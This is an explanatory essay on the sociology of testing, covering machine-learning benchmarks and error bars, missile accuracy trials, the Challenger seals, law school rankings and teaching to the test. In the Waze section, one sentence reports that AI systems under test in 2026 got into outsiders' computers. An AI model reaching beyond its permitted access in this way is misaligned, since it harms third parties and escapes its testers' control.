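# The sociology of testing and machine-learning benchmarks: how evaluation makes systems comparable

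## What a benchmark is and what sociologists mean by a test

A benchmark in machine learning is a task, a dataset and a scoring rule that a community uses to compare systems. Machine-learning programs take their behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer, so nobody can tell how well such a program works by reading its code. Researchers therefore give it problems with known answers and count how many it gets right. If several groups work on the same problems, they can rank their programs. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that competition for places in such rankings has been the main way the field advances.

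The sociology of testing began in the late 1980s, when sociologists who had studied laboratory experiments turned to tests of technology. They wanted to know how people arrange a test and why others believe the result, and both questions also apply to benchmarks.

### The parts of a benchmark

Take an invented case. A city council wants software that sorts residents' letters, and it sets up a benchmark to find the best program.

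The task is to read a letter and name which of the council's five departments should answer it. The dataset is 1,100 past letters, each with a label giving the department that an experienced clerk chose. The council gives developers 1,000 of these as training data, the examples a program learns from. It keeps the other 100 as the test set, which it uses only for scoring. The scoring rule gives a program one point for each test letter on which it agrees with the clerk, and the program's accuracy is the share of possible points it earns. Two developers enter. Heron sorts 90 of the 100 test letters correctly and Finch sorts 80. The council posts both results on its website in a ranked table, called a leaderboard.

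Benchmarks separate training data from test data so that a program can't score well just by memorizing answers. A program that stored all 1,100 letters with their labels would score full marks on them but might fail on the first new letter. Scores can therefore mislead when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train them on huge collections of text from the internet, and Hardt points out that the people who run a test neither know nor control what those collections contain. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation programme that withholds its datasets from developers, according to the trade outlet PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model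 Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list the same parts, though they count the dataset and its split as one. Somebody has to choose each part. The council could have set another task, such as drafting the reply. It could have set a heavier penalty for misdirecting a report of a child in danger, and Finch might then have won. In *Datasets*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the resulting division of labour, in which a benchmark's creators settle the hard questions of what to measure and how, and everyone else has only to beat the best score so far.

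They also explain why everyone needs the same copy of the data. If each developer collected its own letters by the same written procedure, the scores would reflect differences between the letters as well as differences between the programs. In their view, even repeating the procedure with extreme care changes the data enough to make comparing scores hopeless.

### How far chance can move a score

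Heron's 90 per cent depends on which hundred letters the council happened to set aside. With another hundred, Heron might have sorted 87 correctly, or 93. The standard error puts a size on this luck of the draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the formula for questions that a system gets either right or wrong:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

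Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Heron's standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Statisticians usually take 1.96 standard errors on either side as a 95 per cent confidence interval, so Heron's runs from about 84 to 96. MMLU, a multiple-choice examination for language models, has 14,042 questions. At the same score of 90 per cent, its standard error is √(0.09 / 14,042), or about 0.25 points, and the interval extends only half a point each way. Because n is under the square root, a tester needs four times as many questions to halve the error.

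Finch's standard error is 4 points. To get the standard error of the difference between two scores, Miller takes the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which gives 5 points here. The interval for Heron's 10-point lead then runs from 0.2 to 19.8, which barely excludes zero. But because both programs sorted the same letters, Miller's paired method can compare them letter by letter. Suppose both were right on 78 letters, Heron alone on 12, Finch alone on 2 and neither on 8. The 86 letters on which the programs did equally well add very little noise, so the standard error of the gap falls to 3.6 points and the interval narrows to roughly 3 to 17. Many published gaps would fail this kind of check. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluations, a lead of 2 points on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

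The formula for the standard error is also right only if each question is an independent draw from a larger stock of questions. The council can come close to that by picking letters at random from its postbag. People who write benchmarks for language models have no such stock, and Miller asks readers to suppose an unseen, infinite population of questions. The questions may not be independent either. DROP, a reading test, has several questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

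In its *New Report* of February 2026, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider stock of similar questions. Some testers care only about benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a tester has to decide which one the error bar is for.

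Other errors come from how people run the test, and adding questions does not reduce them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried four wordings of the prompt, the instructions that go to the model with each question, on a sample from MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent. The wording mattered much less in this experiment than the choice of questions, but a spread of 1.4 points is still several times the standard error that the formula gives for the full examination. The problem was worse where language models did the grading or labelling. In Messing's examples on safety and political ideology, the simple standard error was 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected one. The formula also does not account for letters that a clerk labelled wrongly.

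### Three claims that people rest on a score

Suppose the council has dealt with all of this and Heron's lead is solid. The council must still work out what it can conclude from that lead. People draw at least three different claims from a leaderboard, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

Score comparability is the claim that two scores were produced under the same conditions, so that the difference between them reflects the systems. It holds in the council's case because both programs sorted the same 100 letters with the same instructions, had one attempt each and were scored by the same rule. It would not have held if Heron's developer had made five attempts and reported the best one.

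In this example, the council's residents write through a web form that makes them pick a subject from a menu, such as "bins" or "parking". Heron has learnt to rely almost entirely on the subject line, while Finch uses the body of the letter. Residents of a neighbouring town send ordinary emails with no menu. On 100 letters from that town, Finch gets 79 right and Heron 61.

Rank transfer is the claim that the order of systems on one test holds on other tests. It has failed here, although nobody made a mistake in the original comparison. It might well hold in a third town that uses the same web form, so anyone who claims rank transfer has to say which other tests they mean.

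A capability claim is the stronger claim that a score measures an ability the system also shows outside the test. The council's press office makes one when it announces that Heron understands what residents need. The claim is false in the neighbouring town. It is also false in the third town, even though Heron wins again there, because matching a menu item to a department takes no understanding of the letter. Testing on ten thousand more letters from the web form would shrink the standard error but would not make the claim true. To expose the error, someone would have to delete the subject lines and run the test again. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures construct validity, and researchers dispute the construct validity of many tests of language models.

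The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka use the theory of psychological testing to build a similar ladder of inferences. The lowest is generalization, from a system's score on the test set to its expected performance on fresh data from the same source. This inference is sound if the system is independent of the test data and the data are random draws from one source, with enough of them. It differs from score comparability, which concerns whether two systems were treated equally. Next is extrapolation to other benchmarks, which needs evidence that results stay stable when the data or the scoring rule change. Conceptualization extends the conclusion to the task in general. It requires that the benchmark capture what people mean by the task, that the data cover the task, and that the scoring rule reflect success at it. Whether these conditions are met is partly a matter of argument.

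This reflects an older disagreement about whether validity belongs to a test itself or to a particular interpretation of its scores. On the first account, a test is valid if, for instance, the ability it is meant to measure causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible and work with the second, which suits benchmarks well. The council's test is good evidence about which program sorts web-form letters better but poor evidence about understanding, and calling the test simply "valid" or "invalid" would hide that difference.

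### Why sociologists study tests

*Put to the test*, Marres and Stark's preface to a 2020 special issue of *The British Journal of Sociology*, defines a test as "an orchestrated attempt to reveal an entity's potentially unknown properties or capacities". Its examples are a drug trial, a pregnancy test and a planetary probe. The council's benchmark fits this definition. Someone orchestrated it by choosing letters, labels and a rule, and nobody knew the outcome beforehand. It was also only an attempt, since the result depended partly on the web form and not just on Heron.

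Sociologists have names for three things in this example. Projection is Trevor Pinch's term for inferring how something will behave in use from how it behaved in a test, which depends on judging the two situations similar. The council projects when it expects next year's letters to resemble last year's. Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale. Under the council's rule, a system loses one point for misdirecting a complaint about a bin and one point for misdirecting a report of a child in danger. Reactivity means that people or organisations change their behaviour because someone is measuring them, as when Finch's developer sees the leaderboard and starts to train on subject lines.

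The deeper reason for studying tests is to understand how arguments about them end. Suppose Finch's developer disputes the result. She says the clerk labelled six letters wrongly. A second clerk can check them, but the developer may then ask who checks the second clerk. She also says that a hundred letters are too few, that the prompt suited Heron, or that next year's letters will be different. Each objection calls for another test, which can be disputed in turn.

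Donald MacKenzie, who studied the testing of missile accuracy, took this point from the philosopher Pierre Duhem. As Marres and Stark (2020) recount in the lead essay of the same issue, MacKenzie argued that people routinely accept most test results as fact, and that neither logic nor reality is enough to explain why. Convention is also needed. Accredited practitioners share a practice about what counts as adequate testing, and they stop questioning results at roughly the same point. Machine-learning researchers have such a practice, and they generally accept a score on a shared test set without asking who wrote the labels.

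The result is still real. Heron agreed with the clerk on 90 letters, and no consensus among experts could have changed that to 70. The data limit what people can reasonably agree on. Within those limits, people settle by convention which of the remaining doubts still count, and sociologists can observe them doing so.

Marres and Stark think the older studies stopped too early. They argue that sociology cannot focus on explaining why experts go unchallenged now that so many people doubt them. They would study what tests lead to. Their example is the nuclear testing of the 1950s, which led to further tests that the physicists who set off the bombs had not planned. Milk was tested for radioactive strontium, and then a survey in St. Louis collected almost 15,000 baby teeth in its first year. Children born in 1954 had four times as much strontium in their teeth as those born in 1951, and the finding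 helped bring about the test-ban treaty of 1963.

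## Missile accuracy tests and the step from test to use

The treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could any longer test a complete nuclear missile from launch to detonation. The United States had done so once, in May 1962, when a submarine launched a Polaris missile over the Pacific and its warhead exploded. Some doubters remained unconvinced because engineers had modified the warhead before the test, and because they thought a submarine's missile was a poor guide to the air force's missiles in underground silos.

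After the treaty, the evidence about those land-based missiles came from ground tests and from flights without a nuclear warhead. Donald MacKenzie studied the arguments over these flights in *From Kwajalein to Armageddon?* (1989) and the book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Marres and Stark point out that he needed a hard case. Engineers' error statistics, produced at remote test sites, look about as free of social influence as anything in technology. If convention matters there, it probably matters in easier cases too.

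### What the test flights measured

The air force fired its intercontinental missiles from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Bunn and Tsipis describe in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983) how it tried hard to make these flights realistic. Officers chose a missile at random from those on duty and had it brought to readiness in its silo. If the missile failed at this stage, they recorded a failure and ended the test. Otherwise they sent it to Vandenberg, where technicians replaced the nuclear warheads with instruments and a randomly chosen crew launched it. Radars and telescopes tracked the flight from both ends of the range. The air force flew a new type of missile 25 to 30 times at first and then five to ten times a year. It could not afford many more flights, because a single missile often cost more than $10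 million.

Analysts used two measures of where the warheads landed. The circular error probable, or CEP, is the radius of the circle, centred on the average point of impact, that contains half of the impacts. The bias is the distance from that average point to the target. An archer whose arrows land close together but well to the left of the bull's-eye has a small CEP and a large bias. A November 1980 article in The New York Review of Books instead centred the circle on the target, so a bias would make the CEP larger.

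A hundred metres mattered because planners wanted to aim missiles at other missiles, which sat in concrete silos. Bunn and Tsipis reckoned that a half-megaton warhead had to explode within about 300 metres of an American silo to destroy it. If impacts scatter randomly around the target, with no bias, the usual formula for the chance of success is:

chance = 1 − 0.5^((300 / CEP)²)

The Soviet SS-19 missile had an estimated CEP of 250 metres, which gives one warhead a 1 − 0.5^1.44, or 63 per cent, chance of destroying a silo. Aiming two warheads at each silo raises the chance to 86 per cent, or 72 per cent if a quarter of the missiles fail. Calculations like this persuaded many people in Washington that a Soviet first strike could destroy most American silos. They also helped to justify a new American missile, the MX, with an official price of $34 billion.

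### Why critics doubted that war would resemble the tests

A missile can steer only in the first minutes of its half-hour flight, while its rockets still burn. Its instruments sense acceleration but not gravity, so engineers load a mathematical model of the earth's gravity into the guidance computer before launch. Once the rockets stop, the warhead falls freely and re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000 metres per second, where wind, air density and the uneven burning of its nose cone push it off course. The effects of gravity and the atmosphere depend on where the missile flies. American test missiles flew west and came down over a lagoon with some of the calmest air in the world. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic, through a different gravity field and into whatever weather they met.

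Richard Garwin, a physicist and former presidential science adviser, set out the objection in the *New York Review* article. Engineers adjusted the guidance instruments after each test shot until the shots landed in the right area. But whenever they fired a new model, or an old one over a slightly different range, the bias changed, and nobody had calculated the change beforehand. There would be no practice shots on the northern route. James Schlesinger had told a Senate subcommittee much the same in 1974, when he was secretary of defense, but Holland and Hoover find that analysts did not really begin to debate the MX in this light until 1981 and 1982.

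Bias troubles a planner more than scatter does. Bunn and Tsipis compare random errors to rolls of a die. An attacker with 2,000 warheads rolls it 2,000 times, so good and bad luck roughly cancel out. But if all the missiles share an error in the gravity model, the attacker rolls only once. A bias below about 100 metres would hardly matter against these silos, but one of 300 metres would cut a single reliable SS-19 warhead's chance of destroying one from 63 per cent to about 35.

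More flights over the same ocean range would shrink the standard error but would not remove the doubt, because they would not reveal a bias that arises only over the Arctic.

Colonel Alan MacLaren, an air force officer at the Pentagon who defended the tests, agreed that gravity and the atmosphere affect a missile but called them "unimportant if we have done our homework right". The homework was a model of the missile's errors. Engineers used the data from each flight to estimate how much each part of the system contributed to the miss, and then calculated the likely miss on another route, with gravity data from satellites. The air force also tried to make the tests more like war. In 1974 it proposed to fire unarmed missiles from working silos in Montana, over several western states, into the Pacific, but Congress refused to pay for it.

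Test records alone could not settle the dispute, because any conclusion about war also depends on the premise that a wartime flight will resemble the test flight in every way that matters. The two sides could accept the same radar tracks and still disagree about that premise. MacKenzie found that people's interests helped explain their positions. Supporters of manned bombers, which competed with missiles for money, had argued in earlier years that hits near a Pacific island proved little about nuclear war. The air force needed accurate missiles to justify its plans for striking military targets that the navy's less accurate submarine missiles could not hit. Yet both supporters and opponents of those plans usually took the accuracy figures for granted, according to the *New York Review* article.

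### Projection from test to use

In *Testing – One, Two, Three… Testing!* (1993), Trevor Pinch generalized the missile argument into an account of projection, the step from test to use. A sound engineer who says "one, two, three" into a microphone assumes that the speaker's voice will behave like his own. Relying on a test depends on accepting such a similarity, so anyone who rejects it can set the test aside without disputing the measurements.

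The missile critics used a difference between test and use to discount a success, but people can also use one to excuse a failure. Pinch had shown this with Malcolm Ashmore and Michael Mulkay in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). They studied a trial in Britain's National Health Service that gave hospital doctors their own budgets, in the hope that they would spend more carefully. The organisers abandoned the trial in one of the three districts and found no firm evidence that doctors in the other two had changed their behaviour. They blamed this on an unusual period of reorganisation in the health service, and an evaluation group still judged the scheme sound "in principle".

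Pinch distinguishes tests by when people run them. Prospective tests are run before a technology goes into service, current tests while it is in service, and retrospective tests after something has gone wrong. His example is the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through one of these joints, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

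The prospective tests included firings of the boosters on the ground. The current tests were inspections after each flight, when engineers looked for soot and damage on the seals. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed both kinds the night before the launch. The forecast put the seals at about 29 degrees Fahrenheit (−2 °C), and Thiokol's engineers wanted to postpone. They showed NASA charts, which the presidential commission on the accident later published. In the coldest launch so far, with the seals at 53 degrees, gas had got past a seal. But gas had also got past one at 75 degrees, and four ground firings between 47 and 52 degrees had shown no leak. In their charts, the engineers attributed the good results on the ground to the way workers had packed the putty in the joints. If that was right, the ground firings were little help in predicting how the seals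 would behave on a cold flight. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and NASA launched.

The best-known retrospective test took place in front of television cameras. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, squeezed a piece of the seal's rubber in a clamp, put it in iced water and showed that it was slow to spring back. This test also relied on projection, from rubber in a glass of water to a joint under pressure. Harry Collins and Pinch wrote in *The Naked Launch* (1998) that the technical cause of the accident was still "not absolutely certain". This limited claim does not make other explanations equally good, since film of the launch showed smoke puffing from the joint at ignition.

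Pinch adds that a test of a technology also tests its user. A missile crew that fumbled the launch would have spoiled the result at Vandenberg, and the budget trial could succeed only if doctors behaved like careful shoppers. Steve Woolgar, a sociologist who spent time at a computer company around 1990, watched volunteers try to set up a new machine. When a volunteer got stuck, the testers had to decide whether to blame the machine, the manual or the volunteer, which also meant deciding what an ordinary user ought to know.

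### The experimenter's regress

Collins had found a related difficulty in physics. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory, with heavy aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Collins describes their problem as a circle, which he calls the experimenter's regress:

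1. To learn whether detectable waves are reaching the earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. To learn whether a detector is good, they need to see whether it gives the right result.
3. The right result is a signal if detectable waves are arriving, and no signal if they are not.
4. So they first need to know whether detectable waves are arriving, which is what they set out to learn.

Most tests avoid the circle because somebody knows the right answer beforehand. A thermometer in boiling water at sea level should read 100 °C, so one that reads 80 is faulty. Weber's critics similarly fed pulses of known energy into the bars and showed that their own way of analysing the signal detected the pulses better than his. Weber replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. The argument was now about whether the pulses were similar enough to real waves, and Collins concluded that experiment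 alone had not ended it and that physicists also had to decide whose work to trust.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes on the philosophy of experiment, thinks Collins made the critics' case look weaker than it was. Weber had reported signals that arrived together at his detector and another laboratory's, but because of a mix-up over time zones, he had compared recordings made about four hours apart. That result could not be defended under any convention about adequate testing. Franklin's example shows that physicists have ways to narrow a dispute before they have to rely on trust, although it does not remove the circle.

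At Kwajalein, analysts could measure a miss without circular reasoning because they knew where the target was. But to learn whether the test range was a good substitute for war, they would have had to compare its results with wartime accuracy, and they were using the range because they had no wartime data.

### Who is most certain

MacKenzie noticed that people's confidence in missile accuracy varied with how close they were to the work. In *Inventing Accuracy* he drew a curve of people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from its making. The curve dips in the middle, and he called the dip the certainty trough. The people closest to the work, who build guidance systems and analyse the flights, know the unresolved problems and have some doubts. Uncertainty is lowest among people in the middle, such as managers and many officers, who are committed to the programme but rely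 on others for the facts. It is highest at the far end, among people who are hostile to the programme or back a rival technology.

MacKenzie's evidence came mainly from his interviews with guidance engineers, officials and officers. Some statements in the 1980 article fit the curve well. Scientists who worked on an instrument for sensing gravity in flight doubted that anyone could build a practical version, while Colonel MacLaren saw no serious problem. An anecdote from the 1960s also fits. When Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank took charge of the Minuteman II missile, he was told in briefings that it was the air force's best programme and had no problems. He then discovered that about 40 per cent of the new missiles were out of action.

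But the curve is only a sketch, because MacKenzie did not measure certainty on a scale or draw a random sample of people. Some cases do not fit it. Schlesinger ran the department that owned the missiles, which should have put him in the trough, yet he was one of the most explicit doubters. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among climate modellers, reported in 2005 that some of the people who built the models were less alert to the models' flaws than scientists who worked with observations. People who build a model can become attached to it as well as knowledgeable about it. The curve is still useful for identifying who may be overconfident, including people who rely on a leaderboard but had no part in making the benchmark.

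### Tests that change the places where people live

MacKenzie opened his 1989 study with the people of Kwajalein, whom the Pentagon had moved off their island to make room for the test range. They lived crowded on a much smaller island nearby, without a reliable water supply. Marres and Stark observe that these people play no part in his explanation. By "the social" he meant the conventions that lead experts to accept a result, so he looked for it inside the test. Marres and Stark grant that this approach suited his purpose, but think it leaves out too much now that companies run tests in daily life.

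Marres and Stark give the example of Waze, a navigation app. When a traffic jam forms, Waze directs most drivers around it but sends a few into it to measure how bad it is. Those drivers may not know they are being used this way. Waze runs its test on the road itself, rather than on a model that may or may not resemble the road, and the test changes the traffic. Marres and Stark describe this as a move from tests within a setting to tests of the setting. This can also happen without anyone intending it, as when AI systems under test in 2026 got into outsiders' computers.

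They also distance themselves from the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who had studied tests outside the laboratory well before them. *On Justification* (1991) treats a test as a moment when people in a dispute must prove their worth by some accepted principle, such as efficiency, loyalty or fame. If two employees compete for a promotion, one with the best sales figures and the other with twenty years at the firm, their employer has to decide whether efficiency or loyalty counts before any test can rank them. The test then ends in a judgement. Marres and Stark care less about that judgement than about what follows from the test. Stark's *Testing and Being Tested in Pandemic Times* (2020) keeps something of both approaches. A test can be a stand-in for something else, and it can also be a critical moment that shows whether a person or an institution stands up to a challenge.

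The newer approach adds to Pinch's account without replacing it. Marres and Stark accept that the problem of what a test stands for will not go away. Waze's measurements of today's traffic jam are only a guide to tomorrow's. A benchmark with a fixed test set is more like the missile tests at Kwajalein than like Waze. Waze changes drivers' journeys while it measures traffic, but testing a program on a hundred old letters affects nobody while the test is running, although the scores may change a good deal once they are released.

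### Which judgements of similarity people can check

Critics have accused this kind of sociology of relativism. If people accept test results because of a convention, the charge goes, then a missile is as accurate as experts agree to call it. *Inventing Accuracy* became a point of contention in the "science wars" of the 1990s, the quarrel between scientists and sociologists over whether science describes the world, as 4S's *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* recalls. (4S is the Society for Social Studies of Science.)

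The charge rests on a confusion between why people stopped asking questions and whether their answer was true. Agreement among experts could not change where a test warhead fell, just as it could not change Heron's score. Finding a convention does not prove the doubters right either. Garwin's doubts rested on his own judgement that the Arctic route differed enough from the Pacific one to matter, and he needed evidence for that as much as MacLaren needed evidence against it.

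Some of these judgements can be checked with evidence, if people can isolate a difference and see how it affects the result. Marres and Stark describe a case from 2017, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski and a colleague reported that a neural network could predict people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Two researchers at Google and a psychologist at Princeton doubted that the predictions were based on faces. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they wore glasses or eyeshadow and whom they were attracted to, and compared the answers with dating-site photographs. They concluded that the predictions were based on how people present themselves in pictures.

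Engineers could check several of the doubts about missiles in a similar way. Gravity over the Arctic affects satellite orbits, so the orbits provide evidence about the northern route, though small irregularities remain. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, and many wartime routes would have covered nearly 10,000, but the Soviet Union also made several flights at full range. Bunn and Tsipis thought that the wartime CEP might still be 10 per cent larger than the test-range estimate. For the attack described above, that would reduce the share of silos destroyed from 72 per cent to 66 per cent.

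Other doubts could not be settled by peacetime tests. In a real attack, the first explosions would throw up dust and debris that could wreck the warheads behind them, and the 1963 treaty ruled out testing this. Bunn and Tsipis roughly estimated that this effect alone would reduce the 72 per cent to 65. Nobody could test how several hundred people would behave if ordered to start a nuclear war.

Engineers can eventually learn from use what tests cannot show, though the evidence may be unclear. In *The Golem at Large*, Collins and Pinch describe how hard it is to say whether American Patriot missiles shot down Iraqi Scuds in the Gulf War of 1991, even though both had flown in combat. Use has provided better evidence about airliners. John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models alone could never establish the reliability that civil aviation has achieved. He credits much of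 it to designs that change slowly and to what engineers learn from millions of flights and the occasional crash. Nobody has such a record for intercontinental nuclear missiles, because no country has fired one in war.

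## School examinations and law school rankings

Unlike warheads, pupils and deans can respond to published results, because they learn what a test counts and have time to prepare for the next one. Researchers can also check whether a school test result holds up by giving the same pupils a second test of the same subject, a kind of evidence that missile analysts could not get in peacetime.

### One scale for different things

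Ranking schools requires putting different qualities on one scale. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens made this process, called commensuration, a topic in sociology in a 1998 article. The most familiar common scale is money. A good library and a good reputation can't be compared directly, but a ranking can give each a score and add the scores together.

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. In the early 2000s, 40 per cent of a school's score came from its reputation, which the magazine measured by asking professors, lawyers and judges to rate schools from 1 to 5. Another 25 per cent depended on how selective the school was, 20 per cent on graduates' jobs and bar examination results, and 15 per cent on resources such as spending per student.

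A formula like this sets the rate at which one measure can make up for another. Students' scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, counted for 12.5 per cent and reputation among professors for 25 per cent. The magazine measured both in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely schools differ. A school whose LSAT figure fell by one standard deviation could make up the loss by gaining half a standard deviation in reputation. No applicant agreed to that rate, and most probably never noticed it.

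The ranking let an applicant with no lawyers in the family compare about 180 schools in a few minutes, which had once taken inside knowledge. But the formula left out tuition fees and teaching quality, and it gave a school no credit for training lawyers for a poor region. In *What's New with Numbers*, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) want researchers to ask how any such number affects what people notice and overlook. They are especially wary of figures that combine other figures, as this ranking does, because people pass them on without the details of how they were produced, such as the survey forms behind a school's rank.

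Some people refuse to use a common scale. Espeland had studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, where a Yavapai community lived. Government planners included the land in their cost-benefit analysis. The Yavapai replied that the land was part of who they were and had no price, and they voted against selling it. They thought a higher offer would repeat the mistake of pricing the land. The government abandoned the dam in 1981.

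### How law schools responded to their ranking

Espeland and Michael Sauder studied law school rankings in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They interviewed well over a hundred deans, professors and administrators at schools of different standing, and also spoke to applicants. They visited schools, read websites and online forums, and analysed figures on ranks and admissions. They explained reactivity by two mechanisms.

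One mechanism was the self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a belief that comes true because people act on it. Suppose the magazine ranks two nearly identical schools 48th and 55th. More of the strong applicants choose the higher-ranked school, its students' LSAT scores rise, and by the next ranking the schools really do differ. Rankings can affect reputation in the same way. A judge asked to rate 180 schools will know only a few of them and may rely on last year's ranking for the rest. Espeland and Sauder found that a school's earlier rank helped predict its later reputation score.

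The other mechanism was commensuration, which changed what people paid attention to. A school in Iowa and one in Florida had hardly been rivals before, but on a single list one school could rise only if another fell, so deans began to watch schools they had never competed with. They also had to explain small drops in rank to alumni and university presidents, even when nothing at the school had changed.

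The people responsible for law school spending and admissions told Espeland and Sauder how rankings affected both. Schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high LSAT scores and away from those who needed it most. They sent glossy brochures to professors at other schools who might fill in the reputation survey. Admissions officers gave the LSAT more weight than they thought it deserved, and careers staff spent time tracking down graduates whose jobs they could count in the school's employment figures.

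Some schools also gamed the formula, raising a figure without improving what it was supposed to reflect. Some admitted students with low scores to part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of its LSAT figure, or took them as transfers a year later. Others hired their own unemployed graduates for a few months. In 2005 *The New York Times* reported that the University of Illinois had claimed spending of $8.78 million on subscriptions to two legal databases, which it said was their market value, when it had paid roughly an eightieth of that.

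Interviews are limited evidence because deans may blame a ranking for decisions they would have made anyway, and Espeland and Sauder had no comparison group of similar but unranked law schools. But the gaming fits the ranking formula so closely that other explanations are hard to believe. A school has no educational reason to move weak applicants into a programme because *U.S. News* ignores it, as the magazine did with part-time programmes until 2009. In 2006, Sauder and Ryon Lancaster had also used admissions figures to show that changes in rank affected both where applicants went and whom schools admitted.

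Even top-ranked law schools found it difficult to leave the rankings. In November 2022 Yale, which had come first every year, stopped supplying data and called the rankings "profoundly flawed", and Harvard and many others followed. *U.S. News* ranked them anyway, using public records. It also changed the formula, giving reputation less weight and dropping spending per student, and again put Yale first, tied with Stanford.

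### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it will corrupt the activity it was meant to monitor. The article *Campbell's Law* repeats his example of police forces judged by the share of crimes they solve. Officers leave complaints unrecorded, or record them only after solving the crimes. They also press suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in exchange for a lighter sentence, which does more harm than a false statistic.

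Campbell also gave an example from schools. Around 1970, a company in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, taught struggling pupils and was paid more if their test scores went up. The company turned out to be teaching them the answers to questions on the final test, which machine-learning researchers would call contamination.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to fail once someone relies on it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. He was writing about monetary policy. Central bankers had observed a steady relationship between the amount of money in the economy and outcomes such as spending, but the relationship broke down when they tried to use it to steer the economy. The popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist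 Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

In a hypothetical school, children who read a lot also spell well, so spelling marks are a fair guide to reading. The head teacher sets a target for spelling, and teachers introduce a daily drill. Spelling marks rise but reading does not improve, so the marks are no longer much of a guide to reading. Goodhart's law describes this change, which happens here without anyone cheating or being harmed. If the teachers use reading lessons for the drill, the children's reading also gets worse. Campbell's law covers that harm, as well as any altering of marks by teachers.

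Neither is a law in the physicist's sense, because neither predicts how large the effect will be or when it will begin. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank that supports testing, points out that Campbell considered measurement essential but wanted it accompanied by qualitative evidence and precautions against manipulation.

### Pupils who took an unfamiliar test

By the late 1980s almost every American state was reporting that its pupils scored above the national average. John Cannell, a physician, drew attention to the pattern, which became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. This was partly for an innocent reason, because publishers compared pupils with a sample who had taken the test years earlier, when scores were lower. But states were also starting to reward and punish schools by their scores, and some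 researchers suspected that teachers were preparing pupils for one particular test.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, examined test results in a large, poor city district that they promised not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B. In the last year of Test C, the median school's mathematics result was 4.25, meaning that its pupils did about as well as a typical American child a little over two months into fourth grade. The result fell to 3.7 with the new test and climbed back to 4.3 by 1990, so the published figures made it look as if the schools had recovered.

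In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 of the district's schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below its 1986 result on the same test. On newer norms, which made the comparison with Test B fairer, the median was 3.7.

Koretz and colleagues also compared individual pupils who had taken two tests. The first number in each pair in the table is the pupils' national percentile on the district's own Test B, and the second is their percentile on the other test. A pupil at the 67th percentile did better than 67 per cent of the national sample.

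| Other test | Reading | Mathematics | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another version of Test B | 57, 55 | 78, 78 | 61, 63 |
| Old Test C | 42, 38 | 67, 51 | 48, 35 |
| New test with the same content in other formats | 42, 35 | 61, 46 | not given |

(The figures are medians in the first two rows and averages in the third.)

The top row addresses the objection that pupils might have done badly on the researchers' tests because nothing depended on them. About 135 pupils took a second version of Test B under the same conditions and did as well as before. Koretz and colleagues admit that the extra practice pupils had had by then could have offset low effort. Still, low effort is a poor explanation for a fall of 16 points in mathematics on Test C when there was none on the other version of Test B.

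For the bottom row, the researchers wrote a new test that covered the same material as Test B but included open questions and questions with several right answers. Because such questions are harder, the researchers first used two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. One of those districts attached little importance to test results, and the other used a different test. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the main district scored 15 points lower in mathematics on the new test.

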